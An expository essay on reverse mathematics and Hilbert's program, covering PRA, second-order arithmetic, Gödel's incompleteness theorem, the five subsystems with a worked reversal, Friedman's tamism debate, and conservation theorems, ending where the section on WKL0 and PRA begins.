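# Reverse Mathematics and Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program

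## Hilbert's consistency program and finitary arithmetic

Reverse mathematics is a branch of mathematical logic that determines which axioms a given theorem needs. Harvey Friedman began it in the mid-1970s, and Stephen Simpson did much to develop it. Its results bear on the program that David Hilbert proposed in the early 1920s to secure the foundations of mathematics. Hilbert wanted to formalize all of mathematics as a system of axioms and rules, and then to prove, by elementary reasoning about finite objects, that the system never yields a contradiction. Most logicians take Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 to show that this plan cannot fully succeed. In *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, Simpson (1988) argued that a substantial part of it still succeeds.

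Hilbert was concerned with the use of the infinite in mathematics. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had rebuilt calculus on infinite collections. Richard Dedekind, for example, matched each real number with a division of all the rational numbers into a lower and an upper part. Then in 1902 Bertrand Russell reported a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system of logic, and the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer later attacked ordinary reasoning about infinite totalities as illegitimate. Richard Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* traces how Hilbert came to base his defence of infinite methods on consistency. Geometry was easy to prove consistent relative to the theory of the real numbers, because the plane of real-number coordinates satisfies the geometric axioms. For the real numbers themselves, Hilbert wanted a direct proof that did not rely on another theory of the same kind, and he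 listed this problem second among the 23 he set mathematicians in 1900.

### Finitary and ideal statements

Hilbert took signs as the starting point for a direct proof. The numerals 1, 11 and 111 are strings of strokes, and anyone can see that 11 followed by 111 gives the same string as 111 followed by 11, which is all that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means. Finitary reasoning is reasoning about concrete finite objects, such as numbers and strings of symbols, without assuming any completed infinite totality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* collects Hilbert's own examples of what counts as finitary. "There is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1", for a particular large prime p, is finitary because it abbreviates a long but finite list of alternatives. "1 + n = n + 1 for any numeral n" is a harder case. Hilbert accepted it only as a claim about any numeral someone supplies, not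 as an infinite conjunction. He thought its negation had no finitary meaning, since nobody can try out all the numbers.

Hilbert called statements that a calculation can settle "real" and the rest "ideal". Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, gives (5 + 7) = (2 × 6) as a typical real statement and identifies the ideal elements of arithmetic as the quantifiers, "for all numbers" and "there is a number". Mathematicians need quantifiers. For example, classical logic holds that either every number has a given property or some number lacks it, a principle that finite calculation cannot justify in general. Hilbert's model was the addition of imaginary numbers to the real numbers, a harmless extension that simplifies the theory of the old objects. In *On the infinite* (1926), a lecture he had given in Münster the year before, Hilbert required a proof that adding ideal elements creates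 no contradiction in the old domain.

Simpson restates the resulting program as three steps:

1. Isolate the unproblematic, finitary part of mathematics.
2. Reconstitute infinitary mathematics as one big formal system.
3. Prove, by finitary means, that the big system is consistent.

### Formal theories and the sentences that matter

A formal theory consists of a precisely specified language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. An algorithm must be able to recognize the axioms and check each use of a rule, so an algorithm can also check whether a given string of formulas is a proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so to show that a theory is consistent, it is enough to show that it does not prove one chosen absurd sentence, usually 0 = 1.

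This makes consistency a statement about finite strings, which is what step 3 requires. It is also a statement about numbers. Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, so that "x is the code of a proof in the theory T of the formula with code y" becomes a mechanically checkable relation between numbers, written Prf_T(x, y). With ⌜A⌝ for the code of a formula A, the consistency of T is the sentence

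Con(T): for every number x, not Prf_T(x, ⌜0 = 1⌝).

Con(T) is a Π⁰₁ sentence, meaning one that states that every natural number has some mechanically checkable property. Another example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To check 100, one tries finitely many pairs until one finds 47 + 53. A single counterexample would refute the conjecture, and a finite computation would confirm the counterexample. A Π⁰₂ sentence states that for every number x there is a number y standing in a mechanically checkable relation to x. Examples are "for every x there is a prime larger than x" and the twin prime conjecture, that for every x there is a pair of primes above x that differ by 2. If there were no twin primes beyond some point, a search from there would go on forever, so the search alone could never establish a counterexample. Euclid's argument shows that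 there is always a prime above x and no larger than x! + 1, and adding this bound to the sentence about primes makes it Π⁰₁.

### Primitive recursive arithmetic

For step 1 Simpson uses primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), following the philosopher William Tait, who argued that PRA captures finitary reasoning exactly, an identification that other philosophers contest. The theory has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number", and symbols for functions that equations define by recursion. Two equations define addition:

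x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Two more define multiplication in terms of addition:

x × 0 = 0

x × S(y) = (x × y) + x

The equations are instructions for calculating. To add 2 and 2, written SS0 + SS0, one applies the second equation twice to get SS(SS0 + 0), and then the first to get SSSS0. In general, given functions g and h already defined, one can define a new function f in PRA by f(x, 0) = g(x) and f(x, S(y)) = h(x, y, f(x, y)). Exponentiation is defined from multiplication in this way, as multiplication was from addition. The functions that handle the codes of formulas and proofs are also defined by this method.

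PRA also has induction, restricted to formulas without quantifiers. From A(0) and a proof that A(x) implies A(S(x)), one may conclude A(x). Hilbert's example 1 + n = n + 1 can be proved this way. The equations for addition give n + 1 = S(n), so it remains to prove S0 + n = S(n). For n = 0, the first equation gives S0 + 0 = S0. If S0 + n = S(n), then S0 + S(n) = S(S0 + n) = S(S(n)), which is the claim for the next number. PRA proves a Π⁰₁ sentence ∀x A(x) by deriving A(x) with x left free, as in this example. Logicians often add quantifiers to the language for convenience, which does no harm as long as induction stays quantifier-free.

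### Second-order arithmetic

Step 2 calls for a system large enough for ordinary mathematics, and Simpson takes second-order arithmetic, or Z₂. It has variables for natural numbers and a second kind of variable for sets of natural numbers. Dean and Walsh (2016), in *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic*, give its axioms compactly. Besides finitely many basic axioms on successor, addition and multiplication, there is an induction axiom: any set that contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains every number. Then there is the comprehension schema, one axiom for each formula φ(n) of the language in which the variable X does not occur free:

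There is a set X such that, for every n, n belongs to X if and only if φ(n).

If φ(n) is "n is prime", the comprehension schema yields the set of all primes. The schema also allows formulas that quantify over all sets of numbers, including the set being defined, which takes Z₂ far beyond finitary reasoning.

Sets of natural numbers can encode real numbers, because each rational has a code number and a real number can be represented by the set of codes for the rationals below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) traces Z₂ to systems in a supplement to the *Grundlagen der Mathematik*, where Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays formalized a good part of real analysis. Simpson remarks that a far stronger theory, such as standard set theory, would serve his purposes equally well as the big system.

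### Why a consistency proof would have been enough

Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's who had sided with Brouwer for a time, objected that Hilbert was securing the consistency of analysis but not its truth. For Π⁰₁ sentences, however, provability in a consistent theory implies truth, as long as the theory contains the equations of PRA, as Z₂ does. If such a theory proves "every number x has the property A", where A is mechanically checkable, then every number does have A.

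1. If the sentence is false, some particular number n lacks the property.
2. A finite computation on n shows this.
3. T contains the equations that govern the computation, so one can copy it line by line into a proof in T. Hence T proves that n lacks the property A.
4. T proves that every number has the property, so T also proves that n has it.
5. T is therefore inconsistent.

Suppose that Z₂ proved Goldbach's conjecture but some even number N > 2 were not the sum of two primes. A finite table could prove this by listing every way to write N as a sum of two positive integers, with a nontrivial factor of one of them or a note that one of them is 1. Z₂ could verify the table, so it would also prove that the conjecture is false and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, every Π⁰₁ sentence it proves is true, even if the proof uses infinite sets.

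Zach finds this argument in a paper that Hilbert published in 1928, and credits the logician Georg Kreisel with making it central to later readings of the program. The argument applies the principle that a statement is either true or false only to the single claim about n, which a calculation decides, so a finitist has no ground for objecting. PRA can carry out the whole argument, so if it proved Con(Z₂), it would also prove every Π⁰₁ sentence that Z₂ proves. In Simpson's terms, Z₂ would then be conservative over PRA for Π⁰₁ sentences. Mathematicians could keep using the infinite freely, knowing that any Π⁰₁ sentence they proved with it could also be proved without it.

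Historians dispute whether this is what Hilbert required. Zach observes that Hilbert never clearly stated conservativity for general finitary statements as an aim, and Franks (2005), in *David Hilbert's Naturalism*, notes how closely the program has become identified with one type of consistency proof. Simpson's version, however, is precise enough to test.

Hilbert's school also had a definite plan for the consistency proof. It replaced quantifiers with terms εₓA(x), each standing for some number with the property A, if there is one, with the axiom that if A(t) holds for any t, then A(εₓA(x)) holds. Suppose a proof of 0 = 1 contains just one such term. The method first replaces the term with 0 throughout and checks the resulting axioms by calculation. An axiom can fail only if A(0) is false and the calculation has produced a number k for which A(k) is true. In that case, the method instead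 replaces the term with the least n for which A(n) is true. Every axiom is then true, and since the rules of inference preserve truth, the last line cannot be 0 = 1.

When several terms are nested, correcting one guess may spoil another, so the proof must show that the corrections eventually stop. Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann believed he had such an argument for number theory, and Hilbert announced the result at a congress in Bologna in 1928. John von Neumann found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure a few years later. By then Gödel had given a general reason why no finitary argument of this kind could work.

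### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Write Prov_T(⌜A⌝) for "there is a number x with Prf_T(x, ⌜A⌝)", that is, "T proves A". The theorem concerns any theory T whose axioms an algorithm can recognize and which contains PRA, or in which one can interpret PRA. It also assumes that Prov_T behaves as a notion of provability should, which the standard proof spells out as three conditions for all sentences A and B:

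- If T proves A, then T proves Prov_T(⌜A⌝).
- T proves that if Prov_T(⌜A → B⌝) and Prov_T(⌜A⌝), then Prov_T(⌜B⌝).
- T proves that if Prov_T(⌜A⌝), then Prov_T(⌜Prov_T(⌜A⌝)⌝).

Under these assumptions, **if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T)**.

The conditions exclude a kind of provability defined by J. Barkley Rosser, on which a proof of A counts only if no proof with a smaller code refutes A. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, a theory can prove its own "consistency" in that sense, but few people would accept this as the consistency Hilbert wanted to prove.

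PRA is consistent and satisfies the hypotheses of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it does not prove Con(PRA). It does not prove Con(Z₂) either. PRA proves that any contradiction in PRA would also be a contradiction in Z₂, so a proof of Con(Z₂) in PRA would yield a proof of Con(PRA). Step 3 therefore fails for the two theories Simpson chose. No other method could achieve its purpose, because Z₂ is not conservative over PRA for Π⁰₁ sentences. Simpson's example is the consistency of first-order arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with induction for every formula that mentions only numbers. This consistency statement is a Π⁰₁ sentence that Z₂ proves and PRA does not.

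In 1931 Gödel left open the possibility that some finitary methods could not be formalized in the systems he considered. Since about 1934 nearly all logicians have agreed that first-order arithmetic can formalize everything Hilbert's school had accepted as finitary. Z₂ contains first-order arithmetic, so step 3 would still fail under this more generous account of finitary reasoning.

The theorem also shows that a consistent theory can prove false Π⁰₂ sentences. If T is a consistent theory to which the theorem applies, then T + ¬Con(T) is also consistent, since otherwise T would prove Con(T). Yet T + ¬Con(T) proves the false statement that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. No computation refutes this statement, because checking finitely many numbers never rules out a larger one. The statement is existential, so it counts as Π⁰₂ with a vacuous universal quantifier in front. Guaranteeing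 that a theory's Π⁰₂ theorems are true therefore requires more than its consistency.

What such a guarantee asserts directly is a reflection principle, the principle that whatever T proves is true, stated for a given class of sentences. Formally it is the collection of all statements

if Prov_T(⌜A⌝), then A

for A in the class. Any reflection principle whose class includes 0 = 1 implies consistency: putting 0 = 1 for A gives "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and since 0 = 1 is refutable, T does not prove it, which is Con(T). By Gödel's theorem, then, a consistent T cannot prove such a principle for itself. For Π⁰₁ sentences the implication also runs the other way, because the five-step argument above derives the truth of A from Con(T) and the provability of A, so that over PRA the two amount to the same thing. For Π⁰₂ sentences reflection is strictly stronger. How little of it a theory can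 prove about itself is the subject of Löb's theorem (1955), by which T proves "if Prov_T(⌜A⌝), then A" only for those sentences A that T already proves.

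## Reverse mathematics: finding the axioms a theorem needs

Gödel's theorem rules out a finitary consistency proof for Z₂ as a whole, but few theorems need all of Z₂. To find out how much mathematics a finitist could still accept, one has to know which axioms each theorem requires. Friedman raised that question in an August 1974 talk in Vancouver, *Some Systems of Second Order Arithmetic and Their Use*, published in the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians (1975). He used "proper axioms" for a theorem to mean axioms that prove the theorem and also follow from it.

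Geometry offers an older example. Euclid's parallel postulate amounts to the claim that through a point off a given line there is exactly one parallel. From antiquity onward, mathematicians tried to derive it from the other postulates. Given those other postulates, the parallel postulate implies the Pythagorean theorem, and the theorem also implies the parallel postulate. Logicians call a proof like the second, from a theorem back to an axiom, a reversal. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians found geometries that satisfy all the other postulates but violate the parallel postulate. By the reversal, the Pythagorean theorem fails in those geometries too, so the other postulates alone cannot prove it.

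The other postulates serve here as the base theory, the assumptions that both proofs may use. A base theory has to be weak, because any two statements that it proves are trivially equivalent over it. If a theory proves B, it also proves "if A, then B" for any A. For example, Z₂ proves both that there are infinitely many primes and that every continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, so the two theorems are equivalent over Z₂. This equivalence gives no information about either theorem. Two statements that the base theory refutes are also trivially equivalent. The equivalence in geometry is informative because the other postulates neither prove nor refute either statement.

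Set theory supplied another precedent. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo defended his axiom of choice as necessary for science, and the other axioms of standard set theory prove it equivalent to the statement that any two sets can be compared in size. But those other axioms would make a poor base theory for calculus because they already prove nearly all of it.

### The base theory RCA₀

In *Base Theory Proposals for Third Order RM/5*, Friedman recalls wanting a theory too weak to prove a large amount of mathematics, yet strong enough that he would not face a "wild zoo" of results at the outset. Logicians now use a theory called RCA₀. The letters stand for "recursive comprehension axiom", where "recursive" is an older word for "computable". The subscript 0 marks a restriction on induction.

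RCA₀ has the language and basic arithmetical axioms of Z₂, but a much weaker comprehension schema. A formula is Σ⁰₁ if it has the form "there is a number m such that θ(n, m)", with θ mechanically checkable, and Π⁰₁ if it has the form "for every number m, θ(n, m)". If a Σ⁰₁ formula φ(n) and a Π⁰₁ formula ψ(n) agree for every n, then RCA₀ proves that the set of all n satisfying φ(n) exists. This set is computable, because one can decide whether n belongs to it by searching simultaneously for a number that confirms φ(n) and a counterexample to ψ(n). Since the formulas agree, exactly one search succeeds. If the formulas mention sets already given, the new set is computable from those sets. RCA₀ restricts induction to Σ⁰₁ formulas.

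Every axiom of RCA₀ remains true if "set" is read as "computable set", so RCA₀ cannot prove any theorem that is false on this reading. It proves the intermediate value theorem, that a continuous function negative at one point and positive at another is zero somewhere between them. But RCA₀ uses classical logic, so it is not a constructive system. Its proof of the intermediate value theorem, for example, relies on a division into cases that constructivists do not accept.

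RCA₀ has variables only for natural numbers and sets of them, so it has to code everything else as one or the other. It can code a pair (a, b) as the single number (a + b)² + a. The pair (a, b) can represent the integer a − b, so 1 is (1, 0), with code 2, while 4 is (4, 0), with code 20, and 5 is (5, 0), with code 30. A rational number is a pair of integers, so 5/4 is (30, 20), with code 50² + 30 = 2,530. A real number is a sequence of rationals x₀, x₁, x₂, … that converges at a guaranteed speed, with no term after xₙ differing from xₙ by more than 2⁻ⁿ.

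For √2, let xₙ be the largest multiple of 2⁻ⁿ whose square is below 2. The sequence begins 1, 1, 5/4, 11/8. The set that codes it contains one number for each pair of a position and a value:

- position 0, value 1 (code 18): 18² + 0 = 324
- position 1, value 1 (code 18): 19² + 1 = 362
- position 2, value 5/4 (code 2,530): 2,532² + 2 = 6,411,026

So √2 is coded as the set {324, 362, 6411026, …}. An algorithm can decide whether any given number belongs to this set, so RCA₀ proves that the set exists. Other sets also code √2, such as those built from rationals that approach it from above, so equality of real numbers is defined as a relation between codes, not as identity of sets. Applying pairing once more codes a sequence of reals as a single set, so theorems about such sequences can be stated in RCA₀.

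### Five systems

Simpson (2006), in *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, restricts Friedman's question to what he calls ordinary mathematics, the branches that do not depend on abstract set theory, such as number theory, geometry, calculus, differential equations and countable algebra. When a theorem of this kind is not provable in RCA₀, it is very often equivalent to one of four axioms. Adding each axiom to RCA₀ gives four more systems, for a total of five standard systems, each of which proves everything the one before it proves and more.

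| System | Characteristic axiom | An equivalent theorem | First-order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | Computable sets exist | None, as it is the base theory (it proves the intermediate value theorem) | IΣ₁ |
| WKL₀ | Every infinite tree of 0-1 sequences has an infinite path | Heine–Borel: if a sequence of open intervals covers [0, 1], finitely many of them do | IΣ₁ |
| ACA₀ | Every arithmetically definable set exists | Every bounded increasing sequence of reals has a limit | First-order arithmetic |
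| ATR₀ | One can repeat an arithmetical construction along any countable well-ordering | Of two countable well-orderings, one is always isomorphic to an initial part of the other | No familiar name |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Every set definable by a Π¹₁ formula exists | Cantor–Bendixson: every closed set of reals is the union of a countable set and a perfect set | No familiar name |

The first-order part of a system consists of its consequences about numbers alone. IΣ₁ is arithmetic with induction restricted to Σ₁ formulas, which are the Σ⁰₁ formulas without set variables.

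In the axiom of WKL₀, a tree is a set of finite 0-1 sequences that contains every initial part of each member. The axiom says that every infinite tree has an infinite path. One can follow such a path by choosing, at each branching, a side on which the tree is still infinite, but no algorithm can identify that side in every case. The logician Stephen Kleene constructed a computable infinite tree with no computable path, which is why RCA₀ does not prove the axiom.

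The Heine–Borel theorem also implies the axiom that every infinite tree of 0-1 sequences has an infinite path. To prove this, it is enough to show that a tree with no infinite path is finite. We match the sequence 0 with the left third of the interval [0, 1] and 1 with the right third, match 00 and 01 with the outer thirds of the left third, and continue, discarding the middle third each time. If a tree has no infinite path, every infinite 0-1 sequence eventually leaves it. For each infinite sequence, we take the shortest initial segment outside the tree and widen its matching piece slightly into an open interval. These intervals and the discarded middle thirds cover [0, 1], so by Heine–Borel finitely many of them are enough. Every 0-1 sequence longer than all those matched with the chosen intervals must then lie outside the tree, so the tree is finite.

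ACA₀ has comprehension for arithmetical formulas, which may contain any number of quantifiers over numbers but none over sets. Friedman showed in 1976 that it proves the same sentences about numbers as first-order arithmetic. ACA₀ also proves the existence of the halting set, the set of codes of programs that eventually stop. A 1972 theorem of Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare yields a model of WKL₀ without the halting set, so WKL₀ is strictly weaker than ACA₀.

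A well-ordering is a linear ordering with no infinite descending sequence. Examples are the natural numbers and the natural numbers followed by a second copy of themselves. In ACA₀, one can apply an arithmetical operation to a set, then to the result, and so on any fixed finite number of times. In ATR₀, one can continue along any countable well-ordering. A Π¹₁ formula has the form "for every set X, …", with only number quantifiers after that. The theorem in the last row concerns perfect sets, which are closed sets without isolated points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its equivalence with the Π¹₁ axiom over ACA₀, not over RCA₀. Some theorems, most famously Ramsey's theorem for pairs, are equivalent to none of the five systems.

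### A reversal in full

The theorem in the ACA₀ row is the monotone convergence theorem. Reversing it means proving from RCA₀ and the theorem that every arithmetically definable set exists.

Arithmetical comprehension follows in RCA₀ if every one-to-one function f from numbers to numbers has a range, meaning that the set of all values of f exists. Take a Σ⁰₁ formula, "there is an m such that θ(n, m)". A computation can check whether m is the least number for which θ(n, m) holds, so RCA₀ proves that the set of all such pairs (n, m) exists. If the set is infinite, list the pairs in the order of their codes and let f(i) be the first member of the pair in position i. Each n has at most one least m, so f is one-to-one, and its range is the set of all n that satisfy the formula. If the set is finite, RCA₀ proves directly that the set of first members exists. For an arithmetical formula with several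 quantifiers, rewrite each "for all" as "there is no exception", then repeat the step for each quantifier, starting with the innermost and using the set from each step in the next.

Now let f be any one-to-one function and add up powers of 1/2:

cₙ = 2^(−f(0)) + 2^(−f(1)) + … + 2^(−f(n)).

These sums increase. They stay below 2 because f never repeats a value, so the terms are distinct members of the list 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which adds up to 2. By the monotone convergence theorem, the sums have a limit c.

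The limit decides which numbers are values of f. Suppose that f begins 2, 5, 1, 6 and that the limit is 0.8.

| n | f(n) | cₙ | 0.8 − cₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.28125 | 0.51875 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.78125 | 0.01875 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.796875 | 0.003125 |

We can find out whether 3 is a value of f by comparing 2⁻³ = 0.125 with the last column. After n = 2 the sums can grow by only 0.01875, so f cannot take the value 3 later, because adding 0.125 would push the sums past their limit. The values up to n = 2 are 2, 5 and 1, so 3 is not a value of f. For 6, the remainder after n = 2 is still larger than 2⁻⁶ = 0.015625, so we have to go on to n = 3, where 6 appears. Without the limit, no finite list of values could have excluded 3, because it might always have appeared later.

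In general, k is a value of f if and only if, for every n with c − cₙ < 2⁻ᵏ, the number k is among f(0), …, f(n). The left side is a Σ⁰₁ condition because it says that there is an i with f(i) = k. The right side is a Π⁰₁ condition because any counterexample n can be verified using a close enough approximation to c. The two conditions are equivalent for every k, so the comprehension axiom of RCA₀ gives the range of f, which completes the reversal.

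The proof in the ordinary direction is short. Given a bounded increasing sequence of reals, ACA₀ provides the set of rationals less than some member of the sequence. Taking the largest multiple of 2⁻ⁿ in this set for each n = 0, 1, 2, … gives a sequence of rationals that converges to the limit at the required speed.

If f lists the halting programs in the order a systematic search finds them, the sums cₙ are computable, but a program that could compute their limit could also decide which programs halt. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this, so the limit is not computable. Monotone convergence is therefore false if "set" means "computable set", and RCA₀ does not prove it. *Lifting Proofs from Countable to Uncountable Mathematics* (2019) calls the reversal well known and adapts it, with little change, to nets, which generalize sequences to index sets that may be uncountable.

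### A theorem that needed less than its proof

A textbook proof may use stronger axioms than its theorem requires. Simpson illustrates this with the existence theorem for ordinary differential equations, usually credited to Giuseppe Peano. The theorem states that if f is continuous near (0, 0), then y′ = f(x, y) with y(0) = 0 has a solution on some interval around 0. The solution need not be unique. For example, y′ = 2√|y| with y(0) = 0 has the solution y = 0 and, for x ≥ 0, also y = x².

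A common proof constructs approximate solutions. Starting at (0, 0), one moves a short distance in the direction given by f, recalculates the direction and moves again, producing a chain of line segments. Repeating this with ever smaller steps gives a sequence of chains. By the Ascoli lemma, a sequence of functions with common bounds on their values and steepness has a uniformly convergent subsequence. The limit of this subsequence solves the equation.

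ACA₀ proves the Ascoli lemma, with some effort, and hence the existence theorem. Simpson asked whether the existence theorem needs ACA₀, and he tried to reverse both statements. The Ascoli lemma does reverse. Applied to constant functions, it implies that every bounded sequence of reals has a convergent subsequence. If the sequence is increasing, the limit of the subsequence is the limit of the whole sequence, so monotone convergence follows, which implies ACA₀.

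The attempt to reverse the existence theorem to ACA₀ failed. This did not prove that no reversal exists, but it suggested looking for a proof in the next weaker system, WKL₀, and Simpson found one. His proof is much harder than the textbook proof because it must avoid the Ascoli lemma, which WKL₀ does not prove. He then proved in RCA₀ that the existence theorem implies weak König's lemma, so any system that contains RCA₀ and proves the existence theorem also contains WKL₀.

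The difference between the two proofs matters for Hilbert's program because ACA₀ proves Con(PRA), while WKL₀ proves no Π⁰₁ sentence that PRA does not prove. Simpson reports that in many other cases, failed reversals have led to proofs in weaker systems. He concedes that deriving axioms from theorems was not part of Hilbert's plan. Hilbert expected to justify all of infinitary mathematics at once, so he had no reason to sort theorems by the axioms they need.

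### How the method took shape

Dedekind came close to the method in 1872. At the end of the monograph that introduced his definition of the real numbers, he derived the monotone convergence theorem from his principle of continuity, then derived the principle from the theorem. But he had no formal base theory, and his principle concerned arbitrary divisions of the line, which the language of Z₂ cannot express directly.

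In the twentieth century the main impulse came from computability theory. In 1949 Ernst Specker published a computable, bounded, increasing sequence with no computable limit. Counterexamples like his showed that a theorem fails if only computable objects are allowed, and they usually also showed how complex the missing object had to be. For example, Georg Kreisel's 1959 work on the Cantor–Bendixson theorem showed that the sets the theorem requires are far more complex than the arithmetical ones.

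Friedman's 1974 talk turned such counterexamples into equivalences. It already included all five systems and the equivalence of ACA₀ with the theorems that Dedekind had considered. His base theory then, RCA, had induction for every formula of the language. In 1976 he replaced it with a theory called RCA₀, essentially a version of PRA with sets, in which induction was quantifier-free. The present axioms of RCA₀ first appeared in print in 1983, in a paper by Friedman, Simpson and Rick Smith on countable algebra. Friedman also coined the name "reverse mathematics", at a meeting session that Simpson had organized.

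During the 1980s and 1990s, Simpson and his doctoral students classified hundreds of theorems from analysis, algebra, logic and topology. His book on the subsystems of second-order arithmetic, first published in January 1999, gathers many of these results and remains the standard reference.

### What a reversal depends on

A reversal applies to one exact formulation of a theorem, and a different formulation may need different axioms. König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree has an infinite path if each of its points has only finitely many branches, is equivalent to ACA₀. If a bound on the number of branches at each point is also given, the lemma is equivalent to WKL₀. Barrett (2020) found a wider spread in Cousin's lemma, which mathematicians use in one modern theory of integration. The lemma states that if a function assigns a positive tolerance to each point of an interval, then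 the interval has a finite division that respects the tolerances. The axioms it needs depend on which functions are allowed. For continuous functions, the lemma is equivalent to WKL₀. For Baire 1 functions, which are the pointwise limits of sequences of continuous functions, it implies ACA₀, and for the limits of Baire 1 functions it implies ATR₀.

The choice of code for real numbers also affects what RCA₀ can prove. A real can be coded by a fast-converging sequence or by the code already introduced with Z₂, the set of all rationals below it. RCA₀ can convert either code for a single real into the other, but it cannot always do this for an infinite sequence of reals. Let rᵢ be 2⁻ⁿ if program number i halts after exactly n steps, and 0 if it never halts. Running program i for k steps is enough to approximate rᵢ to within 2⁻ᵏ. But the set of rationals below rᵢ contains 0 exactly when program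 i halts, so forming these sets for every i requires knowing which programs halt. RCA₀ therefore proves that the sequence of reals exists if they are coded by fast-converging sequences, but not if they are coded by sets of rationals.

In *Coding in Reverse Mathematics 1*, Friedman (2004) defended the sparse language as a practical choice that saves logicians from adding new symbols for each kind of object they analyze. In 1988 Simpson had already answered the objection that so much coding distorts mathematical practice. He argued that the coding is no more arbitrary or burdensome than what mathematicians accept when they develop their subject in standard set theory, where numbers and functions are also represented as sets. He added that one could remove the codes by extending the systems with special variables for real numbers and other objects. If the extension is conservative, the codes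 appear only in the proof of conservativity.

Logicians have since built an extension of RCA₀ of this kind, which has variables for functions of every finite type but proves no new theorems about numbers and sets of numbers. The reply holds for finitary consequences, because the coding of a real number does not affect whether a Π⁰₁ sentence follows. It is a weaker defence of individual equivalences, which can change with the code, as the example of the halting programs shows.

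Reverse mathematics cannot classify theorems that its base theory, RCA₀, already proves, and these include most theorems about finite objects. In *Tamism*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Friedman (1999) remarked that there is almost no reverse mathematics of ordinary statements about numbers. He expected even Andrew Wiles's theorem, which settled Fermat's Last Theorem, to be provable in RCA₀, though he knew of nobody who had checked.

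The other limit worried him more. He described a position he named tamism, the view that the whole pattern of equivalences is an artifact of the base theory. On this view, RCA₀ brings in questions that matter only to logicians, such as which formulas one may use in induction, and a formalization closer to actual mathematics might even allow the consistency proof that Hilbert wanted. One piece of evidence for tamism is that the theory of real closed fields, which covers the algebra of real numbers and Euclidean geometry, has a finitary consistency proof.

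Friedman wanted to refute tamism and thought RCA₀ was unsuited to this, because its axioms mention formulas and a sceptic can always dispute them. He proposed starting with the usual algebraic laws of the integers and adding only facts that mathematicians already use, about vectors, linear transformations, finite sets and polynomials. One of these facts is that every polynomial with integer inputs and values takes a value of least magnitude. He announced, without including the proofs, that the resulting list and IΣ₁ are interpretable in each other and prove the same sentences about the integers in the language of ordered rings. Since IΣ₁ is the first-order part of RCA₀, this would recover the arithmetical part of the base theory from plain mathematics, but not the part about infinite sets.

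In December 1999, Friedman and Simpson discussed how far reversals depend on the base theory. One example was Ramsey's theorem for triples, which states that if every triple of natural numbers is given one of finitely many colours, some infinite set of numbers has all its triples in one colour. Over RCA₀, the theorem is equivalent to ACA₀. Friedman (1999), in *Hilbert's program wide open?*, asked what remains of its strength "without the base theory", and said he did not see how to obtain enough induction and enough noncomputable sets from published theorems alone. Simpson (1999), in *Hilbert's program and RCF*, replied that the results on WKL₀ were still the most significant progress toward Hilbert's goal. He also thought that Friedman's work on real closed fields might point toward a future reverse mathematics without a base theory or coding. Friedman (1999), in *Hilbert's program and RCF*,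 answered the next day that logicians cite reversals to ACA₀ to rule out a finitary reduction of more abstract mathematics, and that these reversals rely on a base theory open to attack. He could not exclude a formal system that covers far more mathematics than WKL₀ and is still conservative over PRA, but he suspected that none exists and was trying to prove this.

Friedman's doubt affects only Simpson's claim that the Ascoli lemma is not finitarily reducible. That claim depends on RCA₀, because the lemma yields ACA₀, and with it Con(PRA), only when combined with the base theory. The existence theorem is finitarily reducible whatever base theory one prefers, because it is provable in WKL₀.

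Friedman then looked for equivalences that rely on neither codes nor axioms about formulas, a project he called strict reverse mathematics. In *Strict Reverse Mathematics 2*, posted in 2003, he reached ACA₀ from a list of axioms that meet these conditions by adding the principle that the terms of any unbounded sequence of positive numbers can be listed in strictly increasing order. This helps determine the range of a function f, because once the values of f are in increasing order, one can tell whether 3 is among them by reading the list until it passes 3.

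## Conservation theorems: when stronger axioms prove no new finitary facts

The finitary reduction of Peano's existence theorem depends on the fact that WKL₀ proves no Π⁰₁ sentence that PRA cannot prove. This is surprising at first, because WKL₀ implies that there are infinite sets no algorithm can compute, while PRA does not mention infinite sets. Logicians proved the result between 1970 and 1985, first by constructing models and then by rewriting proofs.

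### What conservativity means

A theory S is conservative over a theory T for a class of sentences if T proves every sentence of that class that S proves. S may prove much more outside the class. For example, WKL₀ proves the Heine–Borel theorem, which is about sets, and RCA₀ does not. But the two theories prove exactly the same sentences that are only about numbers, so they have the same first-order part.

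A conservation theorem has to name the class of sentences it covers. Weak König's lemma has the form "for every set X there is a set Y" (for every infinite binary tree there is a path). WKL₀ proves it and RCA₀ does not, so WKL₀ is not conservative over RCA₀ for sentences of that form.

Conservativity also requires more than equal consistency strength. Two theories have equal consistency strength if PRA proves that one is consistent if and only if the other is. Rosser's sentence R separates the two notions. R is equivalent, in PRA, to the claim that for every proof of R in PRA there is a refutation of R with a smaller code. This is a Π⁰₁ sentence, because each proof has only finitely many smaller codes to check. Rosser's argument, which can be carried out in PRA, shows that if PRA is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes R. So PRA and PRA + R have equal consistency strength, but PRA +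 R proves the Π⁰₁ sentence R, which PRA does not prove.

Conversely, if S is conservative over a consistent theory T for Π⁰₁ sentences, then S is also consistent, because 0 = 1 is a Π⁰₁ sentence that T does not prove.

### The chain from WKL₀ to PRA

Three theorems connect WKL₀ with PRA.

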